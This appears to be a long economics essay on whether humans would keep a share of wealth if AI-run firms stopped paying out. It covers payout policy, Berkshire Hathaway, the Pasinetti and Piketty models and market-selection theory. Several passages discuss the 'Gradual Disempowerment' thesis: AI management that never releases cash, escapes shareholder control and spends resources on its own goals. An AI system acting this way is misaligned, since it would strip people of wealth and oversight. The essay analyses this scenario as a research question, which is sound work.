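A share whose holder can never get cash is much rarer than a share without dividends. Black lists ways to get money out of a firm that pays no dividends. The firm can buy back shares. If a few people own it, they can give themselves jobs at inflated salaries, or have it buy goods at inflated prices from other firms they own. If ownership is scattered, someone can offer to buy everyone's shares and then do the same. Shareholders with enough votes can also sell the whole firm, or close it and divide what it owns. The shares become worthless only if all of these options are permanently unavailable.

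If investors think that might happen, the price falls long before it does. Suppose they see an even chance that the firm's managers will shut shareholders out forever, so the valuation ratio (the market value of a firm's shares divided by the value of its capital) is 0.5. To keep spending the same amounts as before, the woman has to sell twice as much of the firm each year, and she runs out of shares in the twenty-third year. DeAngelo and Karpoff argue more generally that when a firm pays out too little, shareholders can't make up for it by selling shares or borrowing against them, because the lower price limits the cash they can raise.

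Weak shareholder control therefore affects the human share independently of spending. The profit a firm retains this year matters little if its owners can still get it later.

The woman can live on share sales because the buyers have money from other sources, such as wages or other firms' dividends. If every firm in an automated economy stopped paying wages, interest, taxes and dividends, people could sell shares to each other only until their cash ran out. They could still sell to firms, but the cash they received would be a payout from the business sector as a whole, even if no individual firm called it one. The term i in Pueyo's equation, the payment to households, can therefore reach zero only if people don't want to sell or if no firm will buy. If no firm would ever buy, people could own most of the shares and consume nothing from them.

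### How real firms have handled retention

Large firms usually end up with more cash than good projects. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, calculated that 25 big dividend payers would have been holding $1.8 trillion in cash if they had never paid a dividend. Microsoft stockpiled cash while it faced lawsuits it might lose. In July 2004, with many of them resolved, it announced it would pay shareholders $75 billion over four years, including buybacks of up to $30 billion and a special dividend of $3 a share. Shareholders who had waited were paid late, but under the discounting argument above, that delay is harmless.

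Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran for six decades, has retained for much longer. As South (2026), in *In 1967, Warren Buffett Paid Berkshire Shareholders 10 Cents a Share*, recounts, that payment was the only dividend of Buffett's tenure. Buffett later called it "a bad dream". Berkshire's owners nevertheless became very rich. Funk (2026), in *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock*, reported in November that a class A share had risen above $878,000 and that the company held $377.4 billion in cash at the end of September. (By another count, in MarketWatch's *The biggest takeaway from Berkshire Hathaway's latest quarter* (2026), it held about $357 billion.)

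Berkshire pays no dividends, so a shareholder who wants income from it can sell shares instead. If she owns one class A share, she can exchange it for 1,500 class B shares and sell 45 of them, 3 percent of her holding, for about $26,000. Millions of investors have treated Berkshire shares as real wealth, which is strong evidence that retaining earnings does not by itself take anything from owners.

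Berkshire is weaker evidence about a firm that never pays its owners in any form, because it does buy back shares. According to EconoTimes' *Berkshire Hathaway Repurchased $9.6 Billion in Shares as Earnings Fell* (2026), it bought back $14.4 billion of them in the first nine months of 2026. The $9.6 billion spent in the third quarter was about 75% of operating earnings for that period, a high payout ratio for a company famous for keeping its money. Funk thought the buybacks had probably stopped again once the share price rose. Berkshire's payouts therefore now vary with what management thinks the shares are worth, and investors have good reason to expect more of them.

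Buffett's votes also helped protect Berkshire's policy of retaining its earnings. Tiarsmith (2026), in *In 1967, Berkshire Paid A 10 Cents a Share Dividend*, reports that his 38.4 percent of the votes, far more than his share of the ownership, is passing to four foundations, and that one analyst sees an opening for dividends as a result. After 59 years of retained earnings, Buffett's stake is thus leaving personal ownership as a gift, and it would have done so even if Berkshire had paid a dividend every year.

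### Who would receive the surplus of AI-run firms?

The same disagreement came up in 2025, in the comments on the post announcing the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. One commenter thought that fully AI-run entities might gain the legal status of companies, but expected some humans to still own the surplus these entities generated. One of the paper's authors doubted that owners would keep any useful control. The author admitted to having "very little sense" of what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their firms either. AI systems might be easier to oversee than people, or they might work too fast, and the author didn't know which would matter more. The author agreed that AIs probably wouldn't get strong legal property rights soon, but thought they could acquire something similar in practice.

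The commenter replied that ignorance hasn't hurt shareholders much so far, since people happily buy shares in companies they know little about and those companies mostly serve their interests. The commenter argued that the paper's own assumptions would naturally lead to AI-run companies whose shareholders "get most of the surplus back". Something else would have to go wrong for everybody to lose out, and the commenter asked how the shareholders were supposed to have lost their purchasing power.

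*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a separate critique of the paper, argues that a person can compete by telling AI systems to make as much money as possible, with no oversight, and still own the proceeds. Competition may well force owners to let AIs make decisions, but it is much harder to see why it would force them to give up ownership. If AIs don't earn wages, the critique adds, all income is capital income and goes to the humans who own the capital.

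I find no flaw in that as an account of who would own the firms.

The commenter's question about purchasing power remains open, but the share that never pays suggests one possible answer. If investors came to believe that an AI management would never release cash and that nobody could replace that management, the shares would lose their value even though shareholders kept all their legal rights. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower route, in which people come to accept that AI systems spend some of the economy's resources on their own goals. Profit would then shrink before anyone could retain it or pay it out.

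Both routes require shareholders to lose control of management or stop using it. Ordinary shareholders already have trouble with human managers who waste cash. An entity that never had shareholders would need neither route.

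## What happens when one class saves more than another?

The formulas for the growth gap took the return on capital as given and left out wages. In a real economy, returns and wages both respond to saving. A class that saves heavily builds more machines. Extra machines usually lower the return on each one and raise workers' pay, and workers can save part of that pay and buy machines too. Whether the thriftier class ends up owning everything depends on how strongly returns and wages respond. Economists at Cambridge worked out the basic results in the 1950s and 1960s, using workers and capitalists as the two classes.

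### Workers, capitalists and the rate of profit

*Alternative Theories of Distribution* (Kaldor, 1956) tries to explain how national income divides between wages and profit. The usual explanation was that the split depends on how easily firms can substitute machines for workers, but Kaldor thought this was circular. To measure what an eleventh shepherd adds, one would have to compare ten shepherds with ten crooks to eleven shepherds with eleven slightly worse crooks, keeping the total amount of capital the same. But nobody can add up different tools into one quantity of capital without pricing them, and the prices already depend on the rate of profit.

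Kaldor started from saving instead. Write Y for national income, W for wages and P for profit. Workers save a fraction s_w of their wages, and capitalists save a larger fraction s_c of their profit. Total saving has to equal investment, I:

I = s_w·W + s_c·P.

Since W = Y − P, profit's share of income is

P/Y = (I/Y − s_w)/(s_c − s_w).

Suppose workers save 10 percent of their income and capitalists save 60 percent. If firms invest 20 percent of national income, profits make up 20 percent of it. If firms raise investment to 25 percent, profits rise to 30 percent. The extra demand raises prices faster than wages, which shifts income to capitalists, who save more of it, until saving matches investment. Dejuán notes that this reverses the classical economists' view that the profit rate determines growth.

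Pasinetti (1962), in *Rate of Profit and Income Distribution*, showed that Kaldor's model wrongly gives all profit to the capitalists. Workers who save own capital, and that capital earns profit too.

Let capitalists own K_c and workers K_w, both earning the same rate of profit r. Capitalists have no wages, so their capital grows at the rate s_c·r. In a steady state the economy grows at a constant rate g and each class keeps a constant share of the capital, so capitalists' capital must also grow at g. Therefore s_c·r = g, or

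r = g/s_c.

If growth is 3 percent and capitalists save 60 percent of their profit, the profit rate is 5 percent. The workers' saving rate doesn't appear in the equation, so if workers save more, they come to own more of the capital, but the profit rate stays the same.

How much each class owns does depend on workers. Their capital grows at g only if s_w·(W + r·K_w) = g·K_w. Writing a for the capital share (P/Y) and K for all capital, this gives

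K_c/K = (s_c·a − s_w)/(a·(s_c − s_w)).

Suppose capital receives one third of income, capitalists save 60 percent of their income, and workers save 10 percent of theirs. Capitalists then own 60 percent of all capital. They can keep a positive share only if workers' saving rate is below capitalists' saving rate multiplied by capital's share of income. In this example, workers must save less than 20 percent.

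*The Pasinetti Paradox in Neoclassical and More General Models* (1966), by Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani, examines what happens when workers' saving is above the threshold. The encyclopedia entry *Pasinetti Paradox* describes two possible outcomes, depending on which side of the threshold workers' saving falls. Suppose workers save 25 percent of their income and capitalists save 60 percent. Capital accumulates until the return falls to 4 percent, assuming the capital share stays at one third. Capitalists save 60 percent of that return, so their wealth grows 2.4 percent a year while the economy grows 3 percent. They keep getting richer, but their share of capital tends to zero.

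Wages make this possible because, although workers save a smaller part of each dollar, they receive much more income than capitalists do for each dollar of capital they own. This advantage shrinks as capital's share of income rises. If wages disappeared, the threshold would equal s_c, and any class that saved less than the capitalists would lose ground to them forever.

### When households choose how much to save

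Kaldor and Pasinetti assumed that saving rates are fixed. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey had already considered households that choose how much to save. He conjectured that society would split into thrifty people who had everything they could want and improvident people living at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980.

In Becker's model the economy doesn't grow, households earn wages, and nobody can borrow against future wages. Each household has its own rate of impatience, the return it needs before it will postpone consumption. Suppose one household has a rate of 3 percent and another 4 percent. If capital returns 3.5 percent, the first household saves and the second runs down its wealth. The first keeps accumulating capital until the return falls to 3 percent, then holds what it has. By then the second household has only its wages,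 and the more patient one owns all the capital.

In Becker's model, a one-point difference in patience is enough to leave the less patient household with no wealth. That household lives on its wages, but it chooses to spend them all. Pasinetti's workers, by contrast, kept 40 percent of the capital while saving at a sixth of the capitalists' rate.

If there are no wages and the return on capital stays at 10 percent instead of falling, both households get richer. Under the logarithmic preferences that economists often assume, each household spends a fixed share of its wealth every year, equal to its rate of impatience. That share is 3 percent for the patient household and 4 percent for the other, so their wealth grows at 7 and 6 percent a year, and the patient household's share of total wealth approaches 100 percent. A permanent growth gap depends on this kind of proportional spending. The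 model gives some theoretical reason to expect it, although economists choose logarithmic preferences partly because they make the algebra easy.

### Firms that retain and shareholders who sell

None of these models includes corporations. Kaldor added them in a 1966 paper, and according to Bernardo (2016) his first aim was to show that Pasinetti's result still holds when companies own the capital. The model is useful here because its firms retain profit while shareholders sell shares to pay for consumption.

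Suppose firms invest g·K a year. They raise a fraction n of this by selling new shares and take the rest from retained earnings. If they retain a fraction s_f of their profit,

(1 − n)·g·K = s_f·P, so r = P/K = (1 − n)·g/s_f.

This is Pasinetti's equation with firms in place of capitalists. The profit rate depends on growth and on how firms finance it, and household saving has no effect.

Household saving determines share prices instead. If v is the valuation ratio, all shares together are worth v·K, and in a steady state that value rises by v·g·K a year. New shares account for n·g·K of the rise, so existing shareholders make capital gains of (v − n)·g·K. They spend all their dividends and a fraction c of these gains, and to spend the gains they have to sell shares. The buyers are wage earners saving for retirement, who must absorb both the shares that others sell and the new ones:

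s_w·W = c·(v − n)·g·K + n·g·K.

Solving for the valuation ratio gives

v = [s_w·W/(g·K) − n·(1 − c)]/c.

For example, in an economy with $1,000 billion of capital growing at 5 percent a year, firms invest $50 billion. Of this, $5 billion comes from new shares and $45 billion from retained earnings. If firms retain 60 percent of their profit, profit is $75 billion and the profit rate is 7.5 percent. Wages are $275 billion, and workers save a tenth, or $27.5 billion. They spend $5 billion of it on new shares and $22.5 billion on shares sold by people cashing in gains. If shareholders spend half their gains, v is 1, meaning the shares are worth as much as the capital. If workers saved twice as much, v would rise to 2.1, but the profit rate would still be 7.5 percent.

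If wages fall to half their original level while growth stays at 5 percent, v is 0.45. If wages fall to zero, the formula gives a negative v, which means firms can't sell new shares at any price. If they issue none, v is zero. Shareholders would still want to sell part of any gains, but nobody would have wages to buy with, so there can be no gains.

A firm that retains its earnings can therefore have productive capital and worthless shares. But this result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Firms can buy back their own shares. With c at one half, buybacks equal to a tenth of investment would support a valuation ratio of 0.1, and buybacks equal to investment would support a ratio of 1. Shareholders who save part of their dividends can also buy shares. People who can't sell their shares would presumably stop planning to spend half their gains, but the model holds c fixed. In *Profit-led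 Growth and the Stock Market*, Michl lets investment respond to the valuation ratio and finds that changes in share values can induce enough investment and spending by capitalists to make up for the demand lost when wages fall.

The most important omission for the human share is a foundation that uses its dividends to buy other people's shares. Its purchases can support the share price after wages have disappeared, but only while firms pay out. If firms stopped all payouts, this particular transfer of ownership would end.

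### Piketty's r and g

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) revived these questions with centuries of data on wealth. Piketty compares the return on capital, r, with the growth rate of the economy, g. If capital earns 5 percent and the economy grows at 1 percent, an owner who reinvests a fifth of her income from capital sees her wealth grow as fast as the economy, and reinvesting more raises her share. In Pasinetti's model, her share would eventually stop rising because the return would fall until s_c·r equaled g, but Piketty expects the return to fall much less.

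The prediction of a rising capital share combines two formulas. The capital share is by definition r·K/Y, where r is the return on capital and K/Y is the ratio of capital to annual income. If people save a constant fraction s of income and income grows at rate g, K/Y tends towards s/g. With saving of 12 percent and growth of 3 percent, capital settles at four years' income, and at a 5 percent return it receives 20 percent of income. If growth slows to 1 percent and nothing else changes, capital rises to twelve years' income and the capital share to 60 percent.

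Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's “Second Law of Capitalism” Fundamental?*, object to holding s constant. Piketty's s is net saving, or what people save after replacing worn-out capital. As capital grows relative to income, replacement takes a larger share of gross output. If net saving stayed at 12 percent while growth fell to zero, society would eventually save all of its gross output and consume nothing.

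The textbook model instead holds the gross saving rate constant, so K/Y becomes s/(g + δ), where Y is now gross output and δ is the depreciation rate. With depreciation of 5 percent, a fall in growth from 3 percent to zero reduces the denominator from 8 to 5 percent. If people save 26 percent of gross output, capital rises from about four years' net income to about seven, rather than growing without limit. Krusell and Smith also found that net saving in the postwar United States had fallen along with growth, as their preferred models predict and Piketty's doesn't.

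Krusell and Smith's criticism is strong against Piketty's forecast but weaker against a version with AI. They assume that additional capital becomes less and less productive until it can't sustain growth by itself. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility that capital alone could keep the economy growing because the empirical literature had rejected it, but full automation would make that kind of growth possible.

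### The brake that automation might remove

Trammell and Patel accept that Piketty was probably wrong about the past. Capital needed labor, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell, wages rose, and the inequality from accumulation corrected itself. They compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. If the owners keep digging new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less in total.

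The strength of this brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures by what percentage firms raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. In the standard model with a constant σ, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income changes in proportion to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where L is the amount of labor. Suppose capital starts with one third of income and K/L quadruples. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to 11 percent. If σ is 2, it rises to 50 percent. When σ is exactly 1, accumulation leaves the shares unchanged.

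Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports a low elasticity for the United States. They also point out that with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. In practice, innovation mostly saves labor, which suggests that labor is the bottleneck. Even highly automated industries depend on people somewhere. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital receives only about half the value of computers and electronic products in the United States if one counts everyone along the supply chain, and that this fraction has been very stable.

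Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People could still work, perhaps for very high wages, but production would no longer need them. More robots would be useful even without more people to operate them, so the return on capital would stop falling as capital accumulated. The causation in Pasinetti's equation would reverse, giving g = s_c·r, with technology setting the return and the savers' behavior setting growth. If classes saved at different rates, nothing in the model would then close the gap between the growth rates of their wealth.

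Two other sources of turnover would weaken. Today, young people without capital can save from wages, which is how workers overtake capitalists in Samuelson and Modigliani's case. Founders of new companies can also become rich without inheriting anything, but Trammell and Patel expect this to end once entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

Their essay assumes the high savers will be people. A reader objected in the comments that AIs would more likely end up owning the capital, with the human share falling to roughly zero. The essay's mechanism works the same way for either kind of owner.

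### Would the brake really fail?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from a rising capital share to one of 100 percent. He explains that unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, labor's share reaches zero only if capital accumulates without limit. That requires the return before depreciation to stay above depreciation plus savers' impatience, however much capital accumulates. If the return falls below that sum, for example because land runs short, accumulation stops and the capital share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

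Fast progress makes this condition harder to meet, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent annual return for delaying consumption, capital has to earn more than 33 percent a year before depreciation. Trammell and Patel cite the same 30 percent figure for graphics chips and also consider interest rates of 100 percent, which would easily meet the condition. Neither side can show what the return would be once there were a thousand times as many machines.

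Returns might also fall because machines become cheap so quickly. In the interview, Trammell gave the extreme example of a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year. If the price of a robot falls by 99 percent in the same year, the owner can buy no more ballet tickets than before. But this would lower returns for everyone who owns robots, including AI firms, so it wouldn't narrow the growth gap unless some of the income that capital loses goes to wages.

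In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models an economy in which accumulating capital lowers the return on it, but accumulation doesn't stop as a result. AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, and their saving lowers the interest rate, which can sustain a permanently higher level of capital. Rational pricing doesn't move the economy to that level from a low starting point, but a burst of optimism about AI shares may do so, even if their prices later fall.

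Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they respond to the tax by saving less and consuming more. Less capital gets built, and workers bear the tax through lower wages. This argument is weaker for a tax on AI-held wealth, because a holder that never consumes can't switch to consumption when its return falls. It can still move its investments to another country, though. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, ownership of capital in some host countries gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax based on residence doesn't apply to it.

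Alex Imas, the economist who appeared with Trammell, doubts that labor will lose its value, because he expects people to pay extra for work done by a person. In one of his experiments, people bidding real money valued a unique art print much more if a human had made it. When they learned there would be 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, but the AI print didn't. Imas thinks the same wish for human contact could preserve part of a doctor's job even if machines did the rest, but says economists lack the data to predict how much people would pay for it.

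Available statistics can't settle the question either. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, found that labor's share of American income, correctly measured, did not decline in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That fits the view that capital still needs labor, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if machines could replace people entirely.

### AI-held wealth in the capitalists' place

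Suppose AI-held wealth plays the part of Pasinetti's capitalists and its holders reinvest everything, so that s_c = 1. People earn wages and some return on capital, and save a fraction s_w of their whole income. As long as s_w is below the capital share a, the human share of wealth settles at

h = [s_w/(1 − s_w)]·[(1 − a)/a].

| Capital share of income | Human share if people save 10% | Human share if people save 20% |
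|---|---|---|
| One third | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 70% | 5% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Wages keep the human share of wealth from falling to zero, even though people save far less than the AI systems. Albrecht presents a capital share of 70 percent as a much milder outcome than 100 percent, but it would leave people who save a tenth of their income with only 5 percent of wealth. They could still be much richer than today.

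Even these figures depend on AI firms paying people for work. If AI firms buy no human labor, people earn wages only from one another, and wages can't help them catch up as a group. A barista may save what a customer spends on coffee, but that only moves wealth from one person to another. Human wealth then grows by the returns on people's capital minus what they spend on machine-made goods, so it grows more slowly than AI-held wealth earning the same return. The preference for human work that Imas describes could keep the official labor share high while people's share of wealth still falls.

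Some of the models' assumptions suit AI-held wealth better than they ever suited capitalists, and others fail:

- **Saving rates stay fixed.** An AI system could reinvest everything by rule for centuries, which few families manage. People might not keep a fixed rate, however, and could save more if they saw their wages disappearing.
- **Nobody changes class.** Capitalists have heirs who squander fortunes. AI-held wealth has no heirs, though a legislature could still dissolve the entity that holds it.
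- **The high-saving class owns its capital.** This holds for an ownerless company or a foundation that never spends, but not for a firm with human shareholders.
- **Both classes earn the same return.** Trammell and Patel doubt this even among people, because small investors can't buy into many private companies.
- **Each class starts with some capital.** Pasinetti's long-run shares don't depend on how much, but AI systems would still need a first stake from somewhere.
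- **Everyone has work, and growth doesn't depend on saving.** Neither would hold under full automation, when production would no longer need workers and faster saving would mean faster growth.

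## Does competition favor firms that keep their earnings?

In Pasinetti's and Becker's models, thrifty savers grow richer relative to everyone else, but nothing compels anyone to be thrifty. Pueyo argues that competition does. Firms that pay people lose out to firms that don't, so the payments disappear whether or not anyone wants them to. Economists have long debated a similar claim, the market selection hypothesis, which holds that competition removes firms that fail to maximize profit. That debate concerned how much profit firms make, not how much they pay out. A firm can use its profit to expand, to survive bad years or to reward its owners, so anyone who claims that competition selects firms has to say which of these uses it favors.

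### Profit, growth or survival

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. The travelers on that road keep going, and an observer might credit them with foresight that none of them had. In the same way, a firm survives if it makes a profit, for whatever reason. It only needs to be in a better position than its actual rivals, not to make the largest possible profit.

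Luck can keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is weak evidence for its policies unless one knows how many firms started. Berkshire's 59 years of retained earnings don't show that competition favors retention, because nobody has counted the firms that retained everything and failed.

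A firm that earns $10 million passes Alchian's test whether it keeps the money or pays it all out. Milton Friedman's version does give retained earnings a role. In a 1953 passage quoted in Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), he writes that a business that behaves as if it maximized returns will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson later argued that the retained earnings of profit maximizers grow fastest, so these firms take over. Their argument comes closest to Pueyo's, but in Pueyo's a firm can outgrow equally profitable rivals by paying out less of its earnings.

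### Why maximizing payouts ends in failure

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) provides the best theoretical support for the idea that competition favors firms that hold back cash. In its model, an entrepreneur who needs capital for a project offers investors a plan that sets out how much risk the firm will take and when it will pay out cash. The firm's earnings are random, with a mean of m and a variance of s per year. Its capital at any time is its starting capital plus all its earnings so far, minus all its payouts. If its capital ever reaches zero, the firm fails for good.

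Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value today of all the cash the firm will ever pay out. They reject a definition based on earnings because a firm that maximized the value of its earnings would never pay anything out, and its investors would never see a return, "a conclusion that we find unacceptable". Pueyo expects firms of this kind to win.

An entrepreneur who maximizes payouts still keeps some cash, because it protects the firm against a run of losses. Each extra dollar kept is worth less than the one before. At some level of capital, which Dutta and Radner call the barrier, another dollar is worth as much kept in the firm as paid to investors. The entrepreneur does best by paying nothing while capital is below the barrier and immediately paying out any excess above it. Capital therefore never rises above the barrier, so a long enough run of losses can always bring it down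 to zero, and given unlimited time such a run is certain to happen.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can escape this fate, because its capital tends to drift upwards. If it starts with capital y and pays a constant w a year, with w below m, its probability of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)·y/s].

Suppose a firm starts with $100 million and earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so that s is 400. Investors discount future cash at 5 percent a year. For a firm that can't change its earnings, the barrier b solves

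exp[(λ + θ)·b] = λ²/θ²,

where θ and −λ are the two roots of ½·s·x² + m·x − 0.05 = 0. Here b comes to $84 million.

| Payout policy | Chance of surviving forever | Expected value of payouts today |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million | 0% | $216 million |
| $10 million a year | 0% | $159 million |
| $8 million a year | 63% | $142 million |
| $6 million a year | 86% | $113 million |
| $4 million a year | 95% | $78 million |
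| Nothing | 99% | $0 |

The firm that maximizes payouts lasts about 120 years on average, and fewer than 2 percent of such firms would reach their five-hundredth birthday.

Investors would still fund some of the firms that hold back earnings. Those who put up $100 million for the firm that pays $6 million a year get payouts worth $113 million, which is a good deal unless other firms offer them more. The payout-maximizing firm could offer $216 million, but it doesn't have to. In Dutta and Radner's capital market, every funded firm gives investors the same return per dollar, and the entrepreneur of an unusually productive firm keeps the rest. She can take that surplus for herself or leave it in the firm to make it safer.

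But no investor would put $100 million into the firm that pays $4 million a year, let alone the one that pays nothing. In the model, firms that retain more than their investors would ideally like have an advantage. Firms that never pay don't, because they can't raise money unless they can promise payouts and break that promise once they have the cash.

The selection is also slow. If ten payout maximizers and ten firms that pay out $6 million a year started every year, there would eventually be about 1,200 maximizers operating at any time, while the number of permanent survivors would keep rising by almost nine a year. The survivors would outnumber the maximizers by ten to one after about 1,400 years. Their share of wealth may differ from their share of firms. In another model that Dutta and Radner mention, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, firms that aim to survive become the great majority,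 but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

The extra cash also doesn't make the surviving firms grow quickly. In the example, a firm's average earnings stay at $10 million however much it accumulates, so the firm that pays out $6 million adds about $4 million a year, which is a shrinking percentage of its capital. Dutta and Radner need a limit of this kind on returns, because with constant or increasing returns to scale the maximum profit would be either infinite or zero. Pueyo's argument, however, depends on retained cash continuing to earn a high return.

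Saved earnings protect a firm against bad luck more than against better rivals. In Luo (2009), *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, firms choose their output at random, keep all their profit and leave the market only when their accumulated wealth falls below zero. New firms keep entering and pushing prices down. In the long run, the only survivors are firms that have the best technology and market conditions and happen to produce the most profitable amount.

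### Patient owners and profitable firms

Blume and Easley conclude that selection favors profit-maximizing firms, which looks like the opposite of Dutta and Radner's conclusion. Their basic model has no random shocks and no capital market. Each capitalist owns one firm and can't invest anywhere else, and the firm can buy inputs only with money its owner has left in it. All technologies have constant returns to scale, so a firm with twice the money can produce twice as much.

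Blume and Easley single out the absence of shocks when they compare the two papers, but the papers also define profit maximizers differently. For Dutta and Radner, a profit maximizer chooses its payouts to maximize their value. For Blume and Easley, a profit maximizer gets the most revenue from whatever money is in the firm, and the owner decides separately how much to take out. Both papers can therefore be right, because using capital well gives a firm an advantage, and so does paying out less than investors would like.

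How much an owner takes out of her firm depends on her discount factor, β, which is how much she values the next period compared with this one. R is the return on an extra dollar left in the firm, including the dollar itself. If the ratio of one owner's β·R to another's, multiplied across periods, tends to zero, the first owner's firm shrinks to nothing relative to the second's. If the owners are equally patient, the more profitable firm outgrows the other, but a more patient owner can make up for poor management by taking out less.

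In most of Blume and Easley's examples, owners reinvest the fraction β of their revenue. If one owner reinvests 97 percent and her firm returns 8 percent, her capital grows by about 4.8 percent a year. A rival whose firm returns 9.5 percent, but who reinvests only 95 percent, grows by 4.0 percent. If those returns stay constant, the ratio of the rival's capital to hers halves in about a century, even though the rival's firm has the higher return. This supports Pueyo's claim about retention for an economy where no firm can raise outside money.

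Returns don't stay constant, however, because firms' behavior changes prices. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* credits the economist Israel Kirzner with this objection to Alchian: prices result from what firms do, so firms with the wrong policies may go on making money. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two efficient firms each specialize in one of two goods that people want in roughly fixed proportions. Whenever one firm grows too large, it produces so much of its good that the price collapses and the firm loses much of its capital. The economy can then settle into cycles in which the only survivors are two inefficient firms with a slightly more even mix of goods. An entrepreneur who enters with one of the efficient technologies and a third of the capital loses all of it.

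Prices can also protect a firm. If two equally patient owners each control the only producer of a different good, neither firm can disappear, because the price of its good would rise without limit as its output shrank.

### Can a firm pay out and raise the money again?

The second premise of the reinvestment argument is that firms that pay their owners can't keep up by borrowing or selling new shares. Blume and Easley test a similar idea by adding a capital market to their model. If all investors forecast correctly, they invest only in the firms with the highest return. A firm's size then no longer depends on how much it retained last year, so selection has no further effect.

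When investors disagree, competition selects among the investors, and firms succeed or fail along with their backers. Competition doesn't reliably select the best investors. In one example, one investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone forecast correctly, and another has wrong expectations. The first investor's share of wealth approaches 100 percent only if it starts above roughly 99.9 percent. Otherwise the second investor stays in business and keeps an inefficient firm running by putting new money into it.

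Firms that retain their earnings have a modest advantage because raising money has costs. Suppose a firm earns 10 percent a year on its capital, pays out all its earnings and raises the same amount from investors, losing 5 percent of the new money in fees. It grows by 9.5 percent a year, while a rival that retains everything grows by 10 percent. If the two start at the same size, the first firm takes about 150 years to fall to half the size of its rival.

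Outside finance also weakens Dutta and Radner's result. If a firm can raise new capital cheaply after a run of losses, it can maximize payouts and still survive because investors keep rescuing it. Dutta and Radner argue that their conclusion still holds if each rescue costs more than the last, since the entrepreneur will eventually prefer to close the firm. Copying could also weaken the result. If anyone could instantly make unlimited copies of the most productive firm, investors would never fund a firm that failed to maximize profit. AI might bring some industries closer to that extreme because software is easy to copy, although computers and patents are not.

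Across the whole economy, the new money firms raise has to come from someone's savings. If shareholders spend their dividends, other savers have to provide it. A firm's payout may therefore have little effect on its own growth, even though total saving limits how fast all firms together can grow.

### Do profitable firms grow faster?

If all firms reinvested all their profit and had no other source of growth, a firm with a return 5 percentage points higher than another's would grow 5 points faster. Evidence from manufacturing shows a much looser connection between profit and growth. *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* followed 9,721 French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits led to faster growth in employment and sales, but slower growth in value added, which is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. *Exploring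 the processes of firm growth* (Coad, 2010), which also studied French manufacturers, found that employment growth tends to come first, followed by sales growth and then profit growth. Profit growth was generally not followed by much growth in employment or sales.

In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues examined whether more efficient firms earn higher profits and whether higher profits help firms invest and grow. In large samples of Italian and French industrial firms, more efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but growth had a much weaker relationship with either efficiency or profitability, "if at all existent". They concluded that market selection is much weaker than economists usually assume.

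The pattern extends beyond those two countries. *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) compared manufacturing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found that industries became more productive mainly because individual firms improved, and less because better firms took customers from worse ones. Changes in a firm's relative efficiency affected its growth more than its level of efficiency did, but efficiency and growth were only weakly related in all four countries. The relationship was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

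These studies make it unlikely that retained profit drives most growth among today's manufacturers, but they are weaker evidence about firms run by AI. A profitable firm may fail to grow because its managers see few good projects, don't want a larger firm or pay the profit out. AI managers committed to growth might pursue opportunities that human managers pass up. None of the studies sorts firms by how much of their profit they pay out, so they can't distinguish firms that kept their profit and failed to grow from firms that paid it out.

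### A model in which serving people stops paying

Firms that pay people may also get something in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI systems that serve people can outgrow those that don't, up to a point. The systems belong to lineages, or groups of copies that share a policy. Each copy either uses all its resources to multiply or devotes a fraction of them to serving people. Sometimes a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, hits every copy at once. People then restore some copies, favoring those that have served them, so service acts as insurance against shocks.

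A lineage can also spend resources on recovering by itself. Suppose that people restore a copy that served them with probability s and a copy that didn't with probability 1 − s, and that each restoration allows h more copies to survive into the next generation. A unit of resources spent on people then buys

(2s − 1)·h/c

units of extra recovery after a shock. A unit spent on self-repair buys ζ units. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favors whichever is larger, and that it doesn't favor a mixture except when the two are exactly equal.

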